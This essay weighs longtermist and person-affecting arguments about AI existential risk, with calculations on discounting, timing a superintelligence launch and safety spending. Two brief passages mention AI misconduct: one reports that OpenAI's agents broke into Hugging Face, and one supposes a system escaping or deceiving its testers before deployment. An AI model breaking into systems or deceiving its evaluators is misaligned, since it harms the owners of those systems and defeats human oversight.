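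Longtermists give a distant life the same weight as a present one. Economists often give future benefits less weight, and some of their reasons are uncontroversial, such as the chance that future people will be richer or will never exist. A more disputed reason is pure time preference, which discounts a benefit merely because it comes later. At 1% a year, a life saved 500 years from now would count for less than a hundredth of a life saved today. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) admit in *The case for strong longtermism* that even a modest rate would defeat their argument. They answer that almost all moral philosophers reject pure time preference, although only 38% of the specialist economists in one survey agreed. The moral philosophers have the better case, because it is hard to see why a person's pain should matter less because she is born later.

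Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many people could live in the future. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, it has at least another 200,000 years, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion. Their most cautious scenario assumes 10 billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries, all on Earth, for a total of 10¹⁴ (100 trillion). The total could reach 10³⁶ if people spread across the Milky Way, and 10⁴⁵ if conscious computer minds are also possible.

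Nobody knows which of these futures will happen, so the two philosophers average the number of future lives across them, weighting each future by its probability. Futures with very large populations dominate this expected number. A 50% chance that humanity has no future only halves it, whereas a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years makes the cautious figure about 100 times larger. The philosophers conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion lives.

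These numbers matter only if people can influence the distant future. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the predictable effects of some decisions fade, but they look for exceptions in what they call persistent states, which last an extremely long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity would not evolve again. A dictatorship run by a superintelligence might be another, because its ruler would not age and its AI police could put down every rebellion. An action that makes such a state even slightly less likely could affect everyone who lives afterwards.

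### Multiplying a small probability by a large future

Longtermists put the pieces together in a short formula:

**expected benefit = change in probability × value of the future**

Suppose a safety project lowers the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million. With the modest estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, the expected benefit is 10¹⁴ ÷ 10⁸, or one million lives. With 10²⁴ future lives, the expected benefit is 10¹⁶ lives, over a million times the number of people now alive.

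Greaves and MacAskill compare such projects with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for around $4,000 and are among the most cost-effective ways known to help people soon. For AI, they assume a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would cut that risk by one hundredth, or 0.001 percentage points. The table shows how many lives, or the equivalent, they expect $100 to save.

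| Use of $100 | If 10¹⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ future lives | If 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making superintelligence safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The 0.001 percentage points in the AI row is 1 in 100,000, so on the modest estimate $1 billion saves a billion lives and $100 saves 100 lives.

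On that modest estimate, only AI safety does more good per dollar than bednets, and the AI figures have the weakest evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They cautiously assumed a probability of catastrophe well below the 1–10% that experts tended to give, but the claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes is their own estimate. For anyone sceptical about space settlement and computer minds, the case for AI safety over bednets therefore depends on that guess. With 10²⁴ future lives, AI safety would still do more good than bednets even if the guess were too high by a factor of a billion.

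### "Astronomical Waste": why safety comes before speed

The same reasoning can seem to support accelerationists, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed long before the debate over e/acc. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with stars "illuminating and heating empty rooms", using up energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every century of delay in settling them would mean 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion per second. If the people were simulated on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

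By this count, an inventor who brought space settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any philanthropist. Anyone who thinks AI is the fastest way to settle space therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to build it as quickly as possible.

Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because a catastrophe could prevent settlement altogether. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it. Raising the chance of losing all of it by one percentage point loses the same amount on average. Since galaxies last for billions of years, he calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. Realistically, people could cause a delay of only years or decades. He concludes that, for a utilitarian who wants to maximize total wellbeing, ethics reduces to "Minimize existential risk!"

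Bostrom's ten-million-year figure shows how much delay a gain in safety could be worth, but he isn't recommending such a wait. Waiting has dangers too. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that natural hazards alone would leave humanity an expected 87,000 years or more, which implies a natural risk of at most about 0.01 percentage points over a ten-year delay. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics would add to that. A longtermist should accept the delay if it lowers the risk from AI by more than it raises the other risks, since a lost decade of space settlement hardly matters. For the same reason, a longtermist who favours speed, as Tyler Cowen does, needs to show that faster growth makes the future safer or permanently better, not just that it brings the same future sooner.

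According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, Bostrom used the phrase to describe the loss from a delayed future, but writers who use it to support longtermism now usually mean the loss from a future that fails or goes badly.

### Which acts are best, and what people ought to do

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most. They split it into a claim about which acts are best and a claim about what people ought to do, because someone could accept the first and reject the second. For example, giving away most of your income might do the most good without being your duty.

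The claim about value, axiological strong longtermism, covers the most important decisions people face today, such as which career to choose or how to spend money that could go to any cause. Greaves and MacAskill argue that in those decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, meaning everything after about 100 years, and does much more good there than in the near future. They judge options by what people can know when they choose, so a sensible safety project that fails could still have been the best choice. On their view, bednets can still do a lot of good, but the best options for the far future do many times more.

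The claim about duty, deontic strong longtermism, is that people ought to choose those options. Most people believe that duties and freedoms limit the pursuit of the best result. For example, you may not kill one person for her organs to save five, and you may spend money on your own child that would do more good elsewhere. Greaves and MacAskill try to respect such beliefs by arguing that people ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal is at stake, the best option breaks no serious moral rule, and it demands a comparatively minor personal sacrifice. They compare this to wartime, when people may lose their ordinary freedom to consume luxuries or live with their families. Giving a charity budget to AI safety instead of global health breaks no such rule and costs the donor nothing extra.

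In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen disputes the step from value to duty by rejecting what he calls the Stakes Principle, that high enough stakes make other moral considerations insignificant and oblige people to do whatever is best. Other philosophers resist the step by denying that tiny benefits to a huge number of people can add up to outweigh a large benefit to one person. A donation to AI safety improves any particular future person's prospects by only a minute amount. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can have a duty to vote or cut their carbon emissions, even though this also gives each other person only a minute benefit. They acknowledge an important difference, that a voter doesn't normally pass up the chance to save identified people from dying. A donor who switches from bednets to AI safety comes much closer to doing so. Their claim about duty is therefore weaker than their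 claim about value, and MacAskill's milder longtermism doesn't depend on either.

### Does anyone lose by never being born?

The large numbers in these calculations mostly represent people who will exist only if humanity survives. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, usually those alive now or sure to exist. If everyone died tomorrow, no unborn person would be worse off, because those people would never exist. Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that loss at an average of 40 years from each of six billion lives, which made it comparable in scale to poverty and disease, and far smaller than the loss when future lives are counted.

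Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case for preventing extinction may depend on rejecting such views. But they point out that AI could also produce a future in which a great many people live badly. If a dictator used superintelligence to rule for a million years, billions of people would be born under that regime, and preventing the regime would improve the lives of future people without increasing how many there are.

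A strict person-affecting theorist can reply that a lasting dictatorship would not make later generations worse off. Different people would meet and have children under a dictatorship than in a free society, so within a few generations the two populations would have no members in common. The people born under the dictatorship by then would never have existed without it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Greaves and MacAskill think it counts against the strict view, which would also excuse governments from protecting future people against climate change, because climate policy alters who is born too.

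Their reply works against the strict view but not against a more moderate one, held by people who care how future lives go but see no loss in a life that never begins. These people could share the longtermists' concern about permanent tyranny and still give extinction far less weight. They might also be less willing to wait for AI, since some people alive now will die before its benefits arrive.

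### Can anyone predict effects so far ahead?

A medieval longtermist might have tried to improve the distant future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, and overlooked the value of science. People in 2026 may be overlooking something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill themselves use the medieval example to explain the worry about cluelessness.

Some kinds of ignorance about the far future barely weaken the longtermist argument. Going shopping on Tuesday instead of Wednesday could briefly delay a stranger, change which child he later conceives, and so lead to a tyrant or a great scientist centuries from now. But going on Wednesday could do the same, and since we have no reason to expect either result more from one day than the other, the possibilities cancel out. AI safety research is different because the researchers aim for a particular effect. Greaves and MacAskill argue that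 it would be too pessimistic to think such work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

Another objection is that the probabilities are so arbitrary that the calculation only reflects the opinions of whoever chose them. Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with this. They calculate that for bednets to save more lives per dollar than AI safety, a critic would need to assume 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001% chance of AI catastrophe, and a 0.001% relative reduction in that chance for $1 billion. AI safety would then save only 0.001 lives per $100. They call this combination of assumptions unreasonable, and most AI researchers would probably agree that the assumed chance of catastrophe is too low.

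The cut in risk is harder to defend, because the critic could say that the work might raise the risk instead. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill listed teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind among those doing AI safety work. Both companies were also trying to build the technology that worried the two philosophers, and five years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Safety researchers may have made AI less dangerous than it would have been, or they may have made it more useful and so sped up the race. If a donor can't tell whether a project raises or lowers the risk, a larger future increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm. This is a strong reason to choose projects carefully, but it applies much less to asteroid detection, where Greaves and MacAskill have better data and the risk is far smaller.

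### Tiny probabilities of huge stakes

Suppose you can save a thousand people for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people on average, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But if you take it, you will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always favours such gambles when the prize is large enough, and Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

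Avoiding fanaticism is surprisingly difficult. If a modest benefit is certain, making it very slightly less probable but much larger seems like an improvement. Enough of these steps lead to a minute chance of an immense benefit. Anyone who rejects that final gamble has to reject one of the steps, and say that at some point no increase in the benefit, however large, could make up for a tiny drop in its probability. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that theories that reject a step have serious problems of their own.

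A more practical reply is that the probabilities may not be so small. People wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, a trip with about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and this isn't considered fanatical. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is ten times the cyclist's risk. An individual donor has more reason to hesitate, because at the same rate a gift of $10,000 would lower the risk by 1 in 10 billion. The two philosophers accept that few everyday decisions depend on probabilities that small.

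The objection is strongest against someone who thinks AI is almost certainly harmless but still wants to spend heavily on reducing its risks. Few people in the debate hold that view. Brennan writes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that people who worry about AI generally expect it soon, and that no significant number of them have reorganised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance.

### What if later centuries are just as dangerous?

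In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that humanity's long future depends on surviving every later century as well as this one. Longtermists often write as though getting through this century would be enough. If the risk of extinction is *r* in each century, humanity can expect to last about 1/*r* centuries. That is a thousand centuries at 0.1% but only five at 20%, which is close to the "one in six" that Toby Ord gives for existential catastrophe by 2100.

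Suppose the risk is 20% in every century, and people halve it for this century only. Their chance of surviving the century rises by ten percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries on average, so they gain half a century. If the risk were 2% in every century, halving it for this century would raise their chance of survival by only one point, but survival would be worth 50 centuries, so the gain would again be half a century. In general, if the risk per century is *r*, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth 1/*r* centuries on average, so the gain is *f* centuries, which is only one century even if people remove this century's risk completely.

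Thorstad's model greatly reduces the earlier estimates. If risk stays at 20% per century, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point gains five years, compared with over ten million in Bostrom's estimate. If each century has 10 billion lives, the project that lowers extinction risk by 1 in 100 million saves 500 lives instead of a million. Greaves and MacAskill's $100 for AI safety saves 0.05 lives instead of 100. That is still twice as many as the same money would save through bednets, so AI safety can still rank above bednets even if Thorstad's objection removes the astronomical margin.

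Thorstad also tries assumptions more favourable to longtermists. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its distance from now, a 10% cut in a 20% risk this century is worth half of the present century. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century would be worth about 0.56 of the present century. He finds that longtermists do best by assuming a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but soon falls and stays very low. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, a 10% cut this century is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth 0.4 of a century, because humanity would probably die out later in the period anyway.

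The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its technology, which would greatly reduce existential risk, and Ord expects something similar. Thorstad finds their explanations inadequate. He takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In it, societies spend a growing share of their resources on safety as they get richer, since they have more to lose and less use for extra consumption. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who worry about existential risk worry about new technology. It also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, even though each country would prefer to leave that spending to the others.

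A commenter on *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's forum post about the argument, thought it stranger to assume that risk stays constant than that it falls. Even a constant 0.01% risk per century would leave almost no chance of surviving for ten billion years, which the commenter found absurd. The commenter argued that engineers routinely make aircraft and rockets thousands of times less likely to fail, and that a civilisation trying to survive should be harder to destroy than an aeroplane.

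Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils because the question would need more space than he had, but it is the most important possibility for this debate. MIRI's argument about a "first critical try" suggests a single dangerous transition. If people survived it with an aligned superintelligence, that system might prevent wars and engineered plagues, and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. Later risk could then be very low. Risk could instead stay high if many AI systems competed and each new generation had to be aligned afresh.

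Even a small chance that risk will fall can make survival very valuable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that surviving this century leads to a safe future of 10,000 centuries. That chance alone adds 100 centuries to the expected value of survival, twenty times as much as the constant-risk model gives. Thorstad's objection therefore rules out astronomical values only for someone who is nearly certain that later centuries will be dangerous. But this argument relies on an unlikely future of enormous value, so it will be less convincing to anyone troubled by fanaticism.

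### The TESCREAL critique

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, object more to the longtermist movement than to its arithmetic. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they group longtermism with six other sets of ideas under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism (enhancing humans with technology), extropianism and cosmism (settling space and creating new kinds of minds), singularitarianism (expecting superhuman AI fairly soon), rationalism (the community Yudkowsky founded to improve reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism.

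On its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR, Gebru's research institute, describes her paper with Torres as an explanation of why AI companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work. Gebru and Torres trace the goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. In the part of their abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that the movement's racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people persist among those now pursuing AGI. They add that engineers can test a product with a specific use for safety, but nobody can properly test a system as undefined as AGI. In their view, promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both help to justify building it, while people harmed by present AI get less attention.

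Torres has also attacked longtermism directly. In a passage that Brennan quotes, Torres writes that for a longtermist the deaths of everyone alive would be bad, but "much worse would be the nonbirth of trillions and trillions of future people". Torres asks what longtermists would refuse to do if the goal is paradise.

In Asterisk, a magazine with links to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan replies that Torres mistakes some shared assumptions for a shared ideology. Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen both think that AI will shape the whole future and that intelligence can spread across the stars, but Yudkowsky wants to stop AI and Andreessen wants to speed it up. Brennan thinks the acronym can help outsiders notice such shared assumptions but is a poor guide to what any one person believes. Many effective altruists who worry about AI have no interest in transhumanism.

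The history of eugenics is relevant to who decides what a good future looks like, since a formula that adds up wellbeing doesn't protect people whose lives its users undervalue. That history can't show whether Greaves and MacAskill's calculation is right. The complaint about testing is the strongest part of the paper, and MIRI, itself part of the supposed bundle, makes a very similar complaint about superintelligence.

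Greaves and MacAskill deny that longtermism could justify atrocities. They hold that rules against serious wrongs still apply in all or nearly all cases, and that there is almost always a less brutal way to achieve the same benefit. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the guillotine. Brennan adds that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud committed by Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor. These are fair answers to the charge of fanaticism, but the charge that longtermists neglect people alive today is harder to dismiss. The $1 billion in Greaves and MacAskill's example would save about 250,000 people from malaria if spent on bednets, and a donor who moves it to AI safety accepts those deaths for a 1 in 100,000 chance.

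Brennan replies that large funders such as Open Philanthropy split their money between present and future people, and that concern for the unborn is ordinary, since climate change will mostly harm people who don't exist yet. Brennan also thinks Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts, because anyone who expected AI to cause extinction within 30 years would worry about it: "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it." That is true when the probability of extinction is high, but at 0.1%, whether a donor funds bednets or work on AI risk can depend on their philosophy.

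The two sides are closer on policy than their language suggests. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has called for slowing or halting technological innovation in general. Brennan objects that many people who depend on new medicine would die if innovation ended, and doubts that anyone could enforce a ban on AI research without threatening military force. Torres condemns that part of Yudkowsky's proposal.

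## What follows if only people alive today count?

Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, which is reason enough to fear it without any theory about future generations. A 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. About 62 million people die each year from all causes, so this equals more than fifteen months of ordinary deaths. Someone with a person-affecting view can therefore be alarmed about AI at probabilities far below those that doomers give.

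This person-affecting view can also support building superintelligence quickly. Nearly everyone alive today will die of old age or disease within a century, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Some people would die during a delay, and on this view, benefits to trillions of future people can't outweigh their deaths.

### "You and everyone you know"

In 2022, effective altruists often introduced AI risk by asking people to care as much about their descendants in the year 30,000 as about themselves. Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, thought this was a poor way to warn people about something that might kill them personally. He cited Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that forecast was right, he wrote, unaligned AI might kill anyone under about 50, along with "everyone you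 know".

Alexander thinks longtermists and thoughtful "short-termists" rarely disagree in practice. He had to contrive an example in which they would, a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million present lives, and only a longtermist has a clear reason to prefer preventing the war. He doubts that real choices are so finely balanced. He calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, which good global health charities could save for $30 million. He expects $30 million spent on existential risk to achieve much more than that.

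Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures don't support him here. On those figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety would save 80,000 people alive today, while spending it on bednets would save 250,000. But they assume that the risk of an AI catastrophe is only 0.1% and that the money would remove a hundredth of that risk. If the risk is 1% and the money removes the same share, AI safety work would save 800,000 people alive today. The two causes would save the same number at a risk of about 0.3%.

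### What a government should pay

Governments of rich countries already pay far more than $4,000 to save a life, so AI safety doesn't have to compete with bednets for their money. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. The agencies estimate how much people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death and use this to calculate the value of preventing one death on average. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

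Shulman and Thornley use Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of disaster, or 1.85% per decade if every decade is equally dangerous. They count only disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of under 9 billion. An average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

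They then propose a ten-year programme that includes vaccine research, better detection of new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 180,000 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. Under assumptions they find more reasonable, including a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

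The 0.1-point cut is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and accept that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. AI work accounts for no more than $10 billion of the cost, and on their most cautious figures it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 1 in 65,000. That is a low threshold for useful research, but it doesn't help if the research speeds up the race.

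The two also think the longtermist argument supports policies that voters in a democracy would not accept. A government that adopted it could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would vote that government out. They argue that policies based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk by almost as much and benefit the voters too.

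The Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches much larger sums for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

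People should spend less than this if money removes only part of the risk. Jones expresses the best level of spending as a product of three things:

**spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the answer is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

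Jones's full model gives higher figures. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which still leaves a risk of 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them, where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

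One percent of US GDP is about $280 billion a year, so even Jones's lower figure would pay for Shulman and Thornley's decade of AI work in about two weeks. His averages depend heavily on the ranges he chose, since nobody has measured how much extinction risk a dollar removes. In his simulations, a useless safety programme and a nearly perfect one are about equally likely. The simulations are good evidence that a selfish voter could want a lot of spending, but they don't reliably show how much.

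### Is AI worth the risk if it makes people richer?

Jones's spending model assumes that companies will build advanced AI. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks whether they should. He considers an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He calculates that people should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 10% divided by 1% is ten. In the United States the ratio is about six, and it rises as people get richer.

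The answer depends on how quickly extra money matters less as people get richer. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. If the AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people should then run it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the value of extra money falls somewhat faster, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't start, because 10% yearly growth divided by 2% risk is five, and a year of life is already worth more than five times a year's consumption.

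Longer lives change this result much more than higher incomes do. A person who is already rich gains little from another million dollars but a great deal from another forty years of life. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk "from 4 percent to 25 percent or even more". *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) finds that the case for accepting high risks is weaker if people can pause to work on safety and the economy can grow without advanced AI.

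In a comment on Alexander's post, MacAskill warned that people who worried about AI only for their own sake might realise that aligned AI could give them "a digital immortality of bliss". If they also thought misalignment unlikely, they would become accelerationists.

### Bostrom's operation

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" put safety far ahead of speed, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out the case for speed when only people who already exist count. He argues that AI development should be compared to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, not to Russian roulette. The surgery might kill her at once, but she will die without it.

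His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Suppose people have *m* years left without superintelligence and *L* years with it, and the launch has a probability *p* of killing everyone. Launching gives them (1 − *p*) × *L* years on average, which is more than *m* if

**p < 1 − m/L**

Bostrom sets *m* at 40 years, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. For *L*, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

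The 97% threshold comes almost entirely from assuming that superintelligence would give people 1,400 years to live. If it raised their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200, the threshold would be 80%, and at 60 years it would be 33%. Even a gain of five years would justify an 11% risk. Bostrom's argument can therefore hold for readers who are quite sceptical about immortality. Its weaker point is that it compares launching superintelligence with never launching it, whereas most people who want AI slowed would accept superintelligence later if it were safe.

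### How long to wait for a safer launch

A heart patient might postpone surgery until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's second model the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed fraction each year as safety research advances, while people keep dying of other causes. They should launch when the risk has fallen to

**p\* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)**

Here *m₀* is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), *m₁* is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. Above *p\**, another year of research saves more life than it costs. If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is 0.105 and *p\** is about 19%. The formula gives these waiting times:

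| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

Waits are short when safety research is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk, and when it is very fast, because it soon removes most of the risk. In the middle row of the 1% column, people launch at once despite a 50% chance of killing everyone, because at that pace decades of research would remove too little risk to make up for the deaths in the meantime.

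The table also gives anyone who wants superintelligence soon a strong reason to fund safety research. If the initial risk is 50%, raising the rate of safety progress from 10% to 50% a year shortens the wait by more than five years and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 3%. Jones's case for safety spending is therefore compatible with Bostrom's case for launching soon.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic, and each change moves the launch date. In the case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the changes have these effects when added one after another:

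- **Discounting.** If people care 3% less about each successive year, the distant centuries lose most of their value and the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3. The same discount rate cuts the threshold in the simplest model from 97% to 44%.
- **Better lives.** If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years.
- **Diminishing value of extra years.** Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them on the spot. Using estimates from health economics, Bostrom treats a life ten times as long as only about five and a half times as valuable, and the wait rises again to a little over eight years.

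None of these changes produces a wait of many decades in this case. They also don't make the launch safe, because in the last version people still accept a risk of about 21%.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research probably advances unevenly. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for the first few weeks or months after that, then fast progress for about a year and slower progress for several more. He expects little benefit from waiting any longer.

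Suppose the risk is 20% when the system is ready, halves in the first year and then falls by only 5% a year. A one-year pause is well worth it because it removes ten percentage points of risk. A second year would remove only half a point, but with Bostrom's death rate it would have to remove about two to be worthwhile. People should therefore pause for a year and then launch, with a 10% risk.

Bostrom's slogan for this policy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Under it, developers should move quickly until they can build AGI, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. In some of his scenarios, speeding up the early stage is worthwhile because the period of rapid safety progress then starts sooner. He adds imperfect safety tests, which let people launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. The tests help only if the people in charge respond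 to the results.

Amodei's argument that a pause in 2023 would have been useless relies on a similar belief about when research is most productive. But a system may already be dangerous before a late pause begins. OpenAI, for example, had not released the model that it chiefly blamed for the Hugging Face break-in. If a much more capable system could escape or deceive its testers before deployment, much of the risk would come before Bostrom's pause began, and MIRI's "first critical try" could happen in the laboratory.

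Changes in ordinary mortality would also affect the best date. Waiting would become more dangerous if AI just short of AGI made wars or engineered plagues more likely, and less dangerous if medicine greatly slowed ageing. In Bostrom's example, if mortality fell by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would lose about as many lives as a ten-year wait at present death rates. He also warns that a pause done badly could do more harm than good, and says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

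### How much safety must a year's delay buy?

In Bostrom's model, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than *m₀*(1 − *p*) − *m₁*. The formula includes (1 − *p*) because people who die during the delay lose a long future only if the launch would have succeeded. If the risk is 20%, the year has to lower it by 1.9 percentage points.

This figure is too high for a short delay because the model overstates the death rate. A constant rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it implies 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. The real number is 62 million, or 0.78%, because most people are still far from old age. Counting lives gives a better estimate. A year's delay means losing 0.78% of the population, again multiplied by (1 − *p*), and each percentage point of risk removed saves 80 million people.

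| Risk of catastrophe at launch | Points a year must remove, with Bostrom's death rate | Points a year must remove, with actual deaths | Share of the risk, with actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4 | 0.77 | 77% |
| 5% | 2.3 | 0.74 | 15% |
| 20% | 1.9 | 0.62 | 3% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.39 | 0.8% |

Someone who puts the risk from transformative AI at 1% should hardly ever want a year's delay for the sake of people alive today, because the delay would have to remove most of the risk to be worthwhile. At 20%, they should accept the delay even if it removes only a thirtieth of the risk. In this calculation, a doomer's forecast leads to a decel's policy without longtermist assumptions.

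The correction also lengthens Bostrom's shorter waits. If the risk falls by 10% a year, then under his formula people should launch when it reaches 19%, but with the actual death rate they should wait until it is nearer 7%. The death rate he uses is more accurate for very long delays, because the people alive today will be older by then and will die at a higher rate.

A longtermist would accept the same delay for a far smaller reduction in risk. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom valued one percentage point of existential risk at more than ten million years of delay. At that rate, a one-year delay has to lower the risk by only about one in a billion, which is about six million times less than the 0.62 points in the table. Bostrom later expressed a similar rate in lives. Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* quotes a 2013 passage in which he values a cut of one millionth of a percentage point at no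 less than 100 million lives, more than the number of people who die in a year.

The gap between longtermists and people who care only about the living shrinks if later centuries are as dangerous as this one. On Thorstad's assumption of a constant 20% risk per century, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth five years, so a year's delay would have to remove up to 0.2 points to be worthwhile. A pessimistic longtermist could then want a similar delay to someone who cares only about the living.

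### Who agreed to the operation?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have influenced him most on AI, but he calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent. He doubts that people's real preferences are anything like those in the model. He expects that if you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, they would think the question was crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%.

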